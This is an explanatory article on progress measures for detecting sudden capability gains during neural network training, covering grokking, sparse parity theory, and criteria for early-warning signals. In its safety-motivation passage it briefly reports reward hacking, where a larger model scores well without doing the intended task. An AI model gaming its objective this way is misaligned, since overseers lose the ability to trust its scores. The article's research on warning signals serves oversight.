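# Progress measures for neural network training, and how far they can detect sudden changes

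## Sudden improvement during training

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internals during training to track how far the network has come towards a later change in its behaviour. Researchers are interested in these measures because a network's scores can stay flat for a very long time and then improve suddenly, and anyone who watches only the scores can't see the improvement coming. A progress measure is supposed to change earlier, while the scores are still flat.

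### Training and its scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves the weights by gradient descent, a series of small corrections that may take thousands or millions of steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are badly wrong and close to zero when they are right. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

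When the network picks from a fixed list of answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the network ranks the correct answer first. Both are behavioural metrics, which score only the network's outputs. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the behavioural metric of interest barely changes.

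Engineers hold some examples back from training. They measure training loss and training accuracy on the examples used in training, and test loss and test accuracy on the held-back examples (many papers say "validation" instead of "test"). The difference matters because a network with enough weights can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them without learning anything that applies to new ones. A network that does well on the held-back examples generalises.

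Many runs add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, one step of training with weight decay is

new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction and λ sets the strength of the decay. With λ at 0.001, a weight that the gradient left alone would lose half its size in about 700 steps. Large weights survive only if the gradient keeps rebuilding them, so weight decay favours solutions that do the job with small ones.

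A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at some step of training. Checkpoints let researchers measure what was happening inside the network at those steps after the run has finished.

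### Grokking

The best-known case of late, sudden improvement is grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), based on experiments with small arithmetic tables.

Their most striking example used division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 is 10, which wraps round to 3. The full division table for 97 has a little over 9,000 entries. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the entries and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing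 to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it had to infer the missing entries from the ones it had seen.

Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it started to fall. Someone reading the curves at step 50,000 would have seen a typical case of memorisation and would probably have stopped the run.

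Power and colleagues made that example extreme on purpose, using no weight decay and allowing a million steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. With larger training sets, the training and test curves moved more closely together. On another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% when the network trained on around 25 to 30% of the table. Adding weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise on that table, compared with most other changes they tried.

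On some tables, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the entries they trained on but failed to generalise, even when trained on 95% of the table. A plateau after memorisation is therefore not evidence that generalisation will follow, because a run in which the capability never appears can have the same flat test accuracy as a run that is about to succeed.

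Grokking is easy to reproduce on tasks like these. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and saw it consistently across five seeds, with generalisation after around 10,000 steps. In their set-up it did not happen without regularisation, which means weight decay or other pressures towards simpler solutions. However, the division run of Power and colleagues showed grokking without weight decay, and researchers still disagree about which conditions are essential.

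Grokking is weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly non-standard set-up and in a relatively mild form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe grokking as almost exclusive to closed domains such as a finite table. They also warn that no study has shown that quantitative results about grokking carry over directly to the training of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

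### Two toy tasks

Much of the research on progress measures uses two tasks so small that researchers know exactly what a successful network has to compute.

Addition modulo a prime is the easier to describe. With the prime 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 150, which wraps round to 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses a smaller version to show how two very different solutions can fit the same data. Suppose that the training set, modulo 5, holds 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores those three answers has zero training loss and nothing to offer on 2 + 4. A network that has the rule outputs 1. The training loss cannot tell them apart. And because the test set is just the rest of the same table, nobody can blame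 a failure on test questions of an unfamiliar kind. (The networks that do generalise turn out to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle.)

In the sparse parity task, each input is a string of n bits, each either +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these bits, whose positions are fixed but not given to the network. For example, suppose there are six bits and the hidden positions are 2, 4 and 5. The input (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1) then has the label (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1, and the other three bits are irrelevant.

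The task is hard because it gives no partial credit. A guess that the label is the product of bits 2 and 4 has two of the three positions right, yet it agrees with the true label exactly half the time, because the missing bit 5 is as likely to be −1 as +1. Every wrong set of positions scores at chance, so a learner cannot use its accuracy to tell whether it is getting closer to the right set. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, nevertheless found that a wide range of ordinary networks solve small versions of the problem. For almost all the designs they tried, the error barely moved for a long time and then fell fast.

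### Luck or hidden progress

When a metric stays flat during training and then jumps, the network may have found a solution by luck, after randomness in training moved its weights around without direction. Or the network may have been improving all along in a way the metric doesn't measure.

Sparse parity shows what learning by luck would look like. With 50 bits, of which 3 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A program that tried one at random at each step would have a 1-in-19,600 chance each time and would need 19,600 steps on average. After 15,000 failures it would be no closer to succeeding than when it started, so there would be no internal progress to measure. But success would be more likely on the first step than on any other single step, so across many runs a few should finish very early. Barak and colleagues looked at a million training runs and found none that did.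 They also proved, for some versions of the task, that training makes steady progress while the curve is flat.

Researchers still disagree about how grokking happens. Millidge suggested early on, in 2022, that training wanders at random among the many weight settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Nanda and colleagues reject this for modular addition because measurements inside the network improve before test accuracy does. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a recent preprint, gives chance a more precise role. It proposes that the weights are stuck in a poor solution surrounded by a barrier until noise from training on small random batches pushes them over it. In this account, the logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If that is right,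 one could estimate the typical wait from a run's settings, but not predict when a particular run will escape.

The preprint demonstrates this mainly in deep linear networks, simplified models without the nonlinear steps of a real network. The explanation cannot fully account for grokking on arithmetic tables, because Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without the noise of random batches. They were trained on the entire training set at every step.

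A progress measure might predict a sudden improvement if the improvement is the end of a gradual process, but no measure can predict one that happens purely by chance.

People want warning of sudden changes mainly for safety reasons. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a little extra training, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. The overall loss is not much help either, because it averages over many abilities and an abrupt gain in one may barely change it. Faults can also appear suddenly. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Pan and others in which making a model as little as 30% larger could bring on reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended. That jump came with size rather than training time, but the practical problem is similar, since a clean test result can quickly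 go out of date. A developer with some warning could test for the specific fault, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the training data.

### Phase changes and phase transitions

Many of the terms used for sudden improvement come from physics and are often used loosely. A "phase change" is any steep change in a metric during training, and the term doesn't imply any theory of why the change happens.

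In the strict sense, a phase transition is a change that keeps getting sharper as the system grows. A cluster of a few dozen molecules passes from liquid-like to gas-like over a range of temperatures, whereas a kettle of water boils at a single temperature. To test for a phase transition in a neural network, researchers can repeat the training at several sizes and check whether the change sharpens. One steep curve is not enough, because every real run involves a finite network and finite data. Zhao also requires an order parameter, which is a quantity that distinguishes the two sides of the transition. For example, it might be small while the network memorises and large once it has learned the rule. An order parameter is most convincing when it is something other than test accuracy, since the change in test accuracy is what needs explaining.

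Much of the literature does not separate "phase change" from "phase transition". Nanda and colleagues use the terms interchangeably, and Barez and colleagues say they apply "phase transition" to qualitative shifts in general. "Phase change" is the accurate term for most of the training curves discussed here, and some of their steepness may come from how accuracy counts answers. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), another recent preprint, applies the stricter standard and calls for varying the network's size explicitly, measuring something in its internal representations, and ruling out a smooth crossover. It also notes a rival interpretation in which grokking resembles the slow settling of glass and involves no phase transition.

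### Looking inside a network

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Most progress measures are computed from these activations or from the network's weights.

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. For example, when the network processes a word, a head assigns a weight to each word it can draw on and passes along a mixture of their information in those proportions. A transformer layer usually has several heads working in parallel.

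A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. It may consist of a few attention heads and other components, together with the connections between them.

Ablation means removing part of a network's computation, for example by setting some activations to zero, to see what depends on it. If a behaviour disappears, the removed part was necessary for it on the inputs tested. If the behaviour survives, the removed part may still matter, because another part can perform the same function.

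A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, it might test whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell nouns from verbs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues caution that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

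## What counts as a good progress measure

Researchers agree that a progress measure should reveal learning that doesn't show up in a model's scores, but not on what else it should do. Some published definitions are so loose that a count of training steps would qualify.

### Competing definitions

The term "progress measure" comes from work on sparse parity by Barak and colleagues, which defines it as any number that meets two conditions. It must be a function of the state of training, meaning the weights and any other numbers that the training program carries from step to step. It must also be statistically dependent on the time left until the network succeeds, so that knowing the number changes the odds of different waiting times. If the weights at step t are θₜ and the network will succeed at step T, then ρ is a progress measure when ρ(θₜ) and T − t are not independent. The definition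 sets no minimum strength for the dependence, so a number would qualify even if knowing it only changed the expected wait from 1,000 steps to 999.

Nanda and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They want metrics that precede the sudden change, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly than it does.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on grokking in arithmetic, proposes a third definition. It defines a progress measure as a function of the weights and the step number whose value some rule can convert to 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 when it does not. Test accuracy qualifies with the rule "1 if accuracy is above 99%, otherwise 0", so a measure can satisfy this definition without giving any warning. The preprint's own measure is the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers) that the network uses to represent consecutive integers.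 It changes almost in step with the test loss.

Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number, computed from a network's internals, that varies continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore track the mechanism before the network's behaviour changes. They add that researchers usually work out the mechanism from the finished network, then apply the measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

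### How little the loosest definition rules out

Under the definition of Barak and colleagues, the only processes with no progress measure are those in which the time left doesn't depend on the current state. Suppose that each step of training succeeds with probability 1/1,000, whatever happened before. The chance of still waiting after another s steps is (999/1,000)ˢ, whether the run has just started or has already failed 5,000 times. The expected wait is always another 1,000 steps, so the state of the run can't help to predict it.

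Every other process has at least one progress measure, but it may be worthless. Suppose a program searches for the three hidden positions in the 50-bit parity problem by trying the 19,600 possible sets in alphabetical order instead of guessing at random. After 15,000 failures, only 4,600 sets remain, and the average wait has fallen to about 2,300 steps. The step counter predicts the time left, so it is a progress measure, even though the program has only ruled out wrong answers and has not become better at the task.

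Barak and colleagues use this kind of search as an example and acknowledge that many trivial progress measures exist. This looseness doesn't weaken their argument, because they mainly wanted to refute the idea that training finds the answer by memoryless random guessing, and even a trivial measure is enough for that.

The term "progress measure" causes problems when people use it to claim that a measure shows why a network improved or gives warning of a sudden change. A step counter explains nothing, yet it passes Gu and colleagues' test on any single run, because someone who already knows that the network generalised at step 10,000 can always write the rule "1 from step 10,000 onwards". Nanda and colleagues' causal requirement excludes it, because resetting the counter would not change what the network has learned.

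### Seven criteria and how a measure can fail them

The stricter definitions and the later attempts at forecasting together suggest seven criteria. Each criterion is useful only if there is a test for it that a measure could fail.

A measure should change before the behaviour does. To test this, a researcher picks an alarm threshold, notes the step at which the measure crosses it, and subtracts that from the step at which the behaviour changes. The measure fails if this difference, the lead time, is zero or negative. Even a positive lead time can mislead, because it depends on how the researcher dates the change. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026), a preprint on small transformers, dates grokking from the step at which test accuracy crosses 99%, so an alarm that went off when accuracy had already reached 60% would still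 count as early. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, uses one fixed threshold for all runs. An earlier rule dated the change from a fraction of each run's own best score, and a single outlier late in training was enough to distort the date.

The measure should also change gradually. Zhao shows how a smooth improvement can produce a jump in benchmark results. Suppose an underlying score s rises smoothly, but the benchmark reports 1 if s has reached a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The reported result then jumps when s reaches τ. For example, the probability of the correct answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stays at zero, because one wrong answer is still slightly more probable. A progress measure fails this criterion if it jumps as sharply as accuracy does. Testing this requires closely spaced checkpoints,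 since any change completed between two consecutive checkpoints looks like a jump. Passing the test is not enough to show that a measure is useful, because a count of training steps would also pass.

A causal link is harder to establish. The test is to change the measured quantity, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the behaviour arrives sooner, later or not at all. Weight norm, the overall size of the weights, fails a version of this test in Howe's experiments on handwritten digits. In ordinary runs, the norm is a good predictor of when the network will generalise. But networks could still generalise when interventions held the norm at levels where networks in ordinary runs never generalise, and the median lead time of an alarm based on the norm fell to zero. The norm may still affect the timing in ordinary runs, but a network does not need a particular norm to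 generalise.

Some researchers want more than a causal link. Gu and colleagues complain that nobody has proved that the properties behind existing measures are necessary. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) objects that earlier measures show the weights coming to resemble the final solution, which doesn't establish that the network is already computing any of its intermediate steps. The paper therefore uses probes to look for the intermediate values directly and finds them well before the loss drops. This is better evidence of what the network is doing, though the usual limits of probes apply.

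A good measure also raises no alarm in negative runs, where the capability never appears. Howe separates runs that ended too soon from runs that could not have succeeded, because an alarm in a run that ended too soon may well have been right. The clearest negative runs are those in which the researcher has made the capability impossible, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text when the capability is copying repeated text. In one artificial language, an alarm based on a single precursor went off in all 10 such runs, because the precursor was useful for another part of the task. Even with no false alarms in 10 runs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

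Gu and colleagues' theory implies that their measure could also raise false alarms. In their account, weight decay spaces the embeddings evenly, but gaps in the training data limit how far the network can generalise. When they left a square of about 60 by 60 entries out of the training data for a 97 by 97 table, test accuracy never rose above 57%. If their account is right, the measure could look the same in that run as in a successful one.

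A good progress measure has to predict better than elapsed time and training loss, which take almost no effort to record. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, and all of them learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who guessed step 6,525 every time would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe's internal measure did clearly better, with forecast windows typically 300 steps wide.

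Training loss was a stronger baseline. The best loss threshold, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs from earliest to latest as well as the internal measure did. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. But the loss threshold typically gave only 50 steps of warning before the change, compared with 975 for the internal measure. Howe had planned to compare only rank correlations, which would have made the two look equally good, and now argues that researchers should always report ranking and lead time together.

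To give warning, a measure must be computable during training, without the finished model from that run. Restricted loss and excluded loss, which Nanda and colleagues built for modular addition, don't meet this requirement because both depend on the rotation frequencies that the final network uses, and nobody knows those until training is over. A measure can still rely on other finished models. For example, Howe took a precursor that earlier research had identified, fixed the alarm threshold and applied it to new runs.

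Finally, a measure should carry over to other tasks and settings. A researcher can test this by freezing every part of the measure and applying it to new seeds, a different network or another task. Often only the method of building the measure carries over, and the measure itself has to be rebuilt. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used restricted and excluded loss on networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, but they first had to work out the algorithm for that task and rebuild both measures around it. Alarm thresholds transfer even less well. Howe's fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction. The alarm rule of Wang and colleagues detected four of five grokking runs in one group of seeds and none in another, although the task and the kind of network were the same. When Gu and colleagues added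 layers to their transformer, their measure kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down. On those networks the measure seems not to meet even their own definition, because its value no longer indicates whether the network has generalised.

### Why the criteria conflict

Progress measures that explain more of what a network is learning tend to apply to fewer networks. Restricted loss tracks how well a network could do with only the components of its final algorithm. When it falls, a researcher knows what the network is getting better at. But researchers have to reverse-engineer the algorithm before they can use the measure, and it is useless on a network that solves its task another way. Nanda and colleagues describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task, and they think larger models will need measures that don't depend on the task.

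General progress measures apply to more networks but reveal less about what each network is computing. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measures the information that groups of neurons carry jointly but no neuron carries alone. Calculating this requires no knowledge of the network's algorithm, so in principle the measure applies to any network small enough for the calculation. However, a rise in this joint information would indicate only that the neurons are working together differently, not what they are computing.

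There is also a trade-off between early warning and false alarms. Wang and colleagues fit a simple model to the recent changes in a network's outputs and raise an alarm when the model's error climbs far above its usual level for that run. They tried several thresholds on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
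| 5 times the usual error | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the usual error | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

None of these settings would be much use as an alarm. Yet Wang and colleagues also report a score of about 0.93 for telling the two groups of runs apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score comes from ranking whole runs, with no threshold and no credit for early alarms, so a measure can score well and still be poor at giving warning.

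Preventing false alarms can make a measure less robust. In Howe's experiments on handwritten digits, the best forecaster for ordinary runs combined several signals. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, and no warning in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. It did this partly by using the weight norm, and it stopped working when interventions changed the norm. A simpler probe still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning under the same interventions, but it was more prone to false alarms. A developer who often changes the training settings might prefer the simpler probe, even if it means investigating some false alarms.

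### Explaining a past run and forecasting a new one

Nobody needs a progress measure to meet all seven criteria at once. A researcher explaining a past run already knows that the network improved and when, but wants to know why, and the finished model is the best source of evidence. A researcher forecasting a new run has no finished model and may not care why a measure predicts a change, as long as it does so reliably.

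| Criterion | Explaining a past run | Forecasting a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the behaviour | Needed to show hidden progress | Essential |
| Changes gradually | Needed to show that the progress was gradual | Not needed |
| Causally linked | Essential | Helpful, especially if settings change |
| No alarms in negative runs | A useful check | Essential |
| Beats time and training loss | Not needed | Essential |
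| Computable without the finished model | Not needed | Essential |
| Carries over | Not needed | Needed at least for the next run |

Gradual change in a progress measure matters for explaining a sudden improvement, because the usual claim is that the improvement had a slow cause. Forecasting doesn't require it, since a structure that appears abruptly still gives warning if it appears early enough. Barez and colleagues cite a case in language models where attention patterns that follow grammar formed during a sharp drop in the loss, before scores on a grammar test improved.

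Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are enough to understand grokking on their task, but that they have no general way to predict when the change will come. Wang and colleagues instead aim for a warning signal that marks the likely period of a transition without explaining it.

A measure that explains a past improvement may not forecast a new one. Researchers who know when a network improved can search dozens of internal quantities for one that moved earlier, and they will probably find one even if it has nothing to do with the improvement. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way, and say that signals need testing on outcomes nobody has seen yet. That means fixing the formula, the threshold and the definition of the change before training new runs, then scoring the forecasts once. Howe ran this kind of test on a general-purpose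 measure that had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. The measure raised false alarms on the new runs, and it turned out to have been detecting mostly the experimenter's interventions.

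## Theory: a task where hidden progress can be proved

For most tasks, the evidence for hidden progress comes from measurements of particular networks. Sparse parity is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Barak and colleagues proved that, when an idealised network is trained on this task, the weights that matter keep growing while the error stays close to chance.

### Why the scores stay flat

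A partly correct guess at the k hidden bits predicts the label no better than chance. Multiplying the label by the guess cancels every bit they share, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. If the label is x₂x₄x₅ and the guess is x₁x₂x₄, the product is x₁x₅, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. All the bits cancel only if the guess is exactly right.

Finding the relevant bits takes very little data but a lot of computation. With n = 51 bits, of which k = 4 matter, there are 249,900 possible sets of positions. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples would leave only the right one more than 99% of the time. But a learner would have to check every set to find it. Gradient descent works with averages over examples, and any method that relies on noisy averages needs a number of queries that grows roughly as nᵏ, which is little better than trying every set.

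Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can solve the problem much faster, but only if all the labels are correct. Barak and colleagues' networks could still learn when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, so they can't have been carrying out a disguised form of Gaussian elimination.

### The signal in the gradient

The scores give no hint of which bits matter, but the gradient does. Take a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This is a ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron. Suppose that all its weights start at 1 and that the loss is minus the label times the output, which Barak and colleagues call the correlation loss. The average gradient for weight i is then

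gᵢ = −average of [ y × xᵢ × 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0) ]

where y is the label and the last factor is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it isn't. If bit i is one of the hidden bits, xᵢ cancels out of y and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, nothing cancels and y × xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. So the gradient measures how strongly a majority vote of all the bits correlates with a product of either k − 1 or k + 1 of them. Correlations of this kind are called Fourier coefficients. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller product, so the gradient is larger for the hidden bits.

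For example, suppose there are five bits and the label y is x₁x₂. For bit 1, y × x₁ is x₂, and a single bit agrees with the majority of the five in 11 cases out of 16. For bit 3, y × x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, which agrees with the majority in 7 cases out of 16. The gradient has size 3/16 for bit 1 and 1/16 for bit 3, so computing the gradients exactly would reveal the hidden positions before training began.

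The Fourier gap, γ, is the margin by which every hidden bit's coefficient exceeds every irrelevant bit's in absolute value. It is 1/8 in the five-bit example. If each gradient estimate is off by less than γ/2, the k largest entries are at exactly the hidden positions. An average over B examples has an error of roughly 1/√B, so the number of examples needed is proportional to log(n)/γ².

For the majority vote, γ shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1). With 51 bits, 4 of them hidden, the gradient is about 0.0011 for a hidden bit and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one, and 1/γ² is about 870,000. This difference between the gradients exists from the start of training, but a batch of a few dozen or a few hundred examples is far too noisy to show it.

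Barak and colleagues used the gap to prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn sparse parity. The proof requires an even k, starting weights that are each +1 or −1, and batches of about nᵏ examples. With batches that large, a single step reveals the hidden positions, and training then adjusts only the output layer. The theorem therefore shows that the gradient contains enough information to solve the task, but not that an ordinary network makes gradual progress through a long plateau.

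### Growth behind a flat error

To prove gradual progress, Barak and colleagues used an idealised network they call a disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the inputs into k equal blocks, computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the sums together. They assumed that each block contains exactly one hidden bit.

Take k = 3, with 100 inputs per block and every weight starting at 1. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, so those weights stay at 1. The gradient for the relevant weight in each block has the size of the product of the other two relevant weights. All three start equal and grow together, so if training takes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, each of them obeys

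dw/dt = w², starting from w = 1.

The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

Whether a block's sum has the right sign depends on how w compares with the noise from the other 99 inputs. Each adds +1 or −1 at random, and their total is typically about √99, or roughly 10. The relevant weight matches that only at t = 0.9. The error at each time follows from a formula in the proof:

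| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 50 | below 0.001% |

The error doesn't change until t = 2/3, even though the relevant weight, w, triples from 1 to 3 by then. The total of 99 values of +1 or −1 is always odd, so this growth never changes the sign of any block's sum.

Barak and colleagues' Theorem 6 covers the general case of k hidden bits, where k is at least 3, and m inputs per block. The share of training time spent with an error of 49% or more is at least 1 minus a term proportional to m^(1−k/2). This share is about 67% in the example above. It would be about 97% with 10,000 inputs per block, and about 96% with four hidden bits and 100 inputs per block. The theorem assumes that the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, which happens half the time if their signs are random.

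In this theorem, the error plateaus but the exact correlation loss does not. The loss is −w³, so it falls from −1 to −8 by the time the error has been flat for half of training. In practice that fall would be hard to see, because the network's output on a single example is typically around 1,000 in size, and distinguishing the change from noise would require averaging over roughly 20,000 examples.

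A further theorem covers training on random batches, even of one example, which takes about m^(2k−1) steps. The batches move the irrelevant weights at random, but the proof shows that with suitable learning rates these weights stay below 1.5 in size, while the small updates to the relevant weights add up in one direction.

### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues' experiments covered more realistic networks than their theorems. They tried 15 main set-ups, including ordinary two-layer networks and single neurons with unusual response curves, on problems with up to 30 bits, up to 4 of them hidden. For every combination of network, starting distribution, loss and batch size, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Small transformers also learned, though less reliably.

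None of a million runs had succeeded early, which was already evidence against random guessing. Barak and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights, with different random batches each time. The loss curves were similar across these runs, but changing the starting weights changed the timing a lot. If batch noise were moving the weights around until they happened to reach a solution, waiting times should have varied widely with the batches.

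A random search would also get faster with more neurons, since a thousand neurons could test a thousand guesses at once. Barak and colleagues tested networks with up to 3 million neurons on problems with 30, 40 and 50 bits, running each setting 1,000 times. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons barely reduced the typical training time, although they made very slow runs rarer.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that width becomes more useful when each neuron starts with only a few non-zero weights. Each neuron has its own Fourier gap, which depends on its starting weights, and a few lucky neurons can find the hidden bits from much less data than the rest. A wider network is more likely to contain some of these, so width can partly make up for a small training set. Chance determines the starting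 weights, but the lucky neurons still learn by following the gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a preprint, argues that the useful resource is the diversity of the neurons, not simply their number.

The plateau also depends on the network. On the same task, Barak and colleagues used large batches and 1,000 neurons that raise their input to the power k. The error then fell steadily from the start, so progress was no longer hidden.

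### Weight movement as a progress measure

The theory suggests a simple progress measure, which is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = the largest value of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)| over all weights i.

Each weight moves partly at random, because every batch is different, and partly in a consistent direction, because of the average gradient. The random movement grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the consistent movement grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the consistent movement per step is one-fiftieth the size of the random movement, its total overtakes the random total after about 2,500 steps. The relevant weights have the strongest consistent movement, so after enough steps the largest movement should mostly reflect learning.

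In Barak and colleagues' plots, the measure rises throughout the plateau. As a control, they also trained a network on noise, and its weights still moved, but in a clearly different pattern. This control matters because some weight will move further than the others even when there is nothing to learn.

Weight movement can be computed during training without knowing the hidden positions. But Barak and colleagues offered it as an illustration and did not set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms. On a later parity-matching task, it gave no warning. The measure also depends on how training updates the weights. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a preprint on grokking, studies a method whose steps have a fixed length whenever the gradient isn't exactly zero. Under this method, weights can keep moving even when the network is learning nothing useful.

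Barak and colleagues also tracked the Fourier gap itself. In a network with a single wave-shaped neuron, the gap was positive at the start and tended to grow during training, which their theory does not explain. They calculated it by going through all 2ⁿ possible inputs, which is feasible for 15 bits but not for 50.

These measurements are easy to interpret because the researchers chose the hidden bits and knew which weights should grow. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), another preprint, uses sparse parity for the same reason. It trains a network on many parity tasks at once and finds that the loss on each task drops sharply but at different times, so the drop in their combined loss is 22.6 times as wide as the typical individual drop. The separate drops are visible only because the researchers know which tasks to look at, and nobody has a list of the equivalent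 tasks for a language model.

### Later proofs and their assumptions

Some later proofs use more ordinary training. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that a standard ReLU network can learn the two-bit case when both layers train together on small random batches. The number of examples needed is nearly proportional to n. In the first phase of training, neurons develop largely independently, and a few pick up the signal. In the second, those few grow and come to dominate the output. This is closer to gradual hidden progress than a proof in which one enormous batch reveals the answer, but it covers only two hidden bits.

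For larger k, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of examples from about n^(k+1) to about n^(k−1), which is essentially the best possible for gradient methods of this kind. The method ignores gradients below a threshold and otherwise moves each weight by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its gradient. It still needs starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about n^(k−1) examples. The designer also has to know how many bits are hidden, because the neurons raise their input to the power k.

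The assumption about starting weights matters a great deal when most of the bits are relevant. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied labels that depend on all or nearly all of the bits. With random starting weights of +1 or −1, a two-layer network can learn the task in a reasonable number of steps. With starting weights from a bell curve, which are more common in practice, gradient descent on the correlation loss does no better than guessing unless it runs for an exponentially long time. For the parity of all n bits, they proved that the network still learns after small random changes, of size around 1/n, to the +1 and −1 weights.

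Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain why bell-curve weights make parities harder to learn. When all weights are equal in size, the Fourier coefficients of the majority vote shrink fairly slowly as the number of relevant bits grows. When the weights vary in size, some bits count more than others in the vote, and the typical coefficient shrinks exponentially. The gradient is then so weak that training with added noise amounts to a random walk. Their guarantee of failure is too weak to be useful for parities of three or four bits, so it doesn't conflict with Barak and colleagues' success with bell-curve weights on small problems. But it does mean we can't assume the mechanism works at every size.

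The difficulty of the task also depends on whether the examples are independent. All the results above assume that they are. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), a preprint, studies inputs that follow a random walk, so that each is a modified copy of the one before. A change in the label is then evidence that one of the bits that just flipped is relevant. For any fixed k, a two-layer network trained with a loss that exploits the order of the examples can learn the parity in a number of steps proportional to n.

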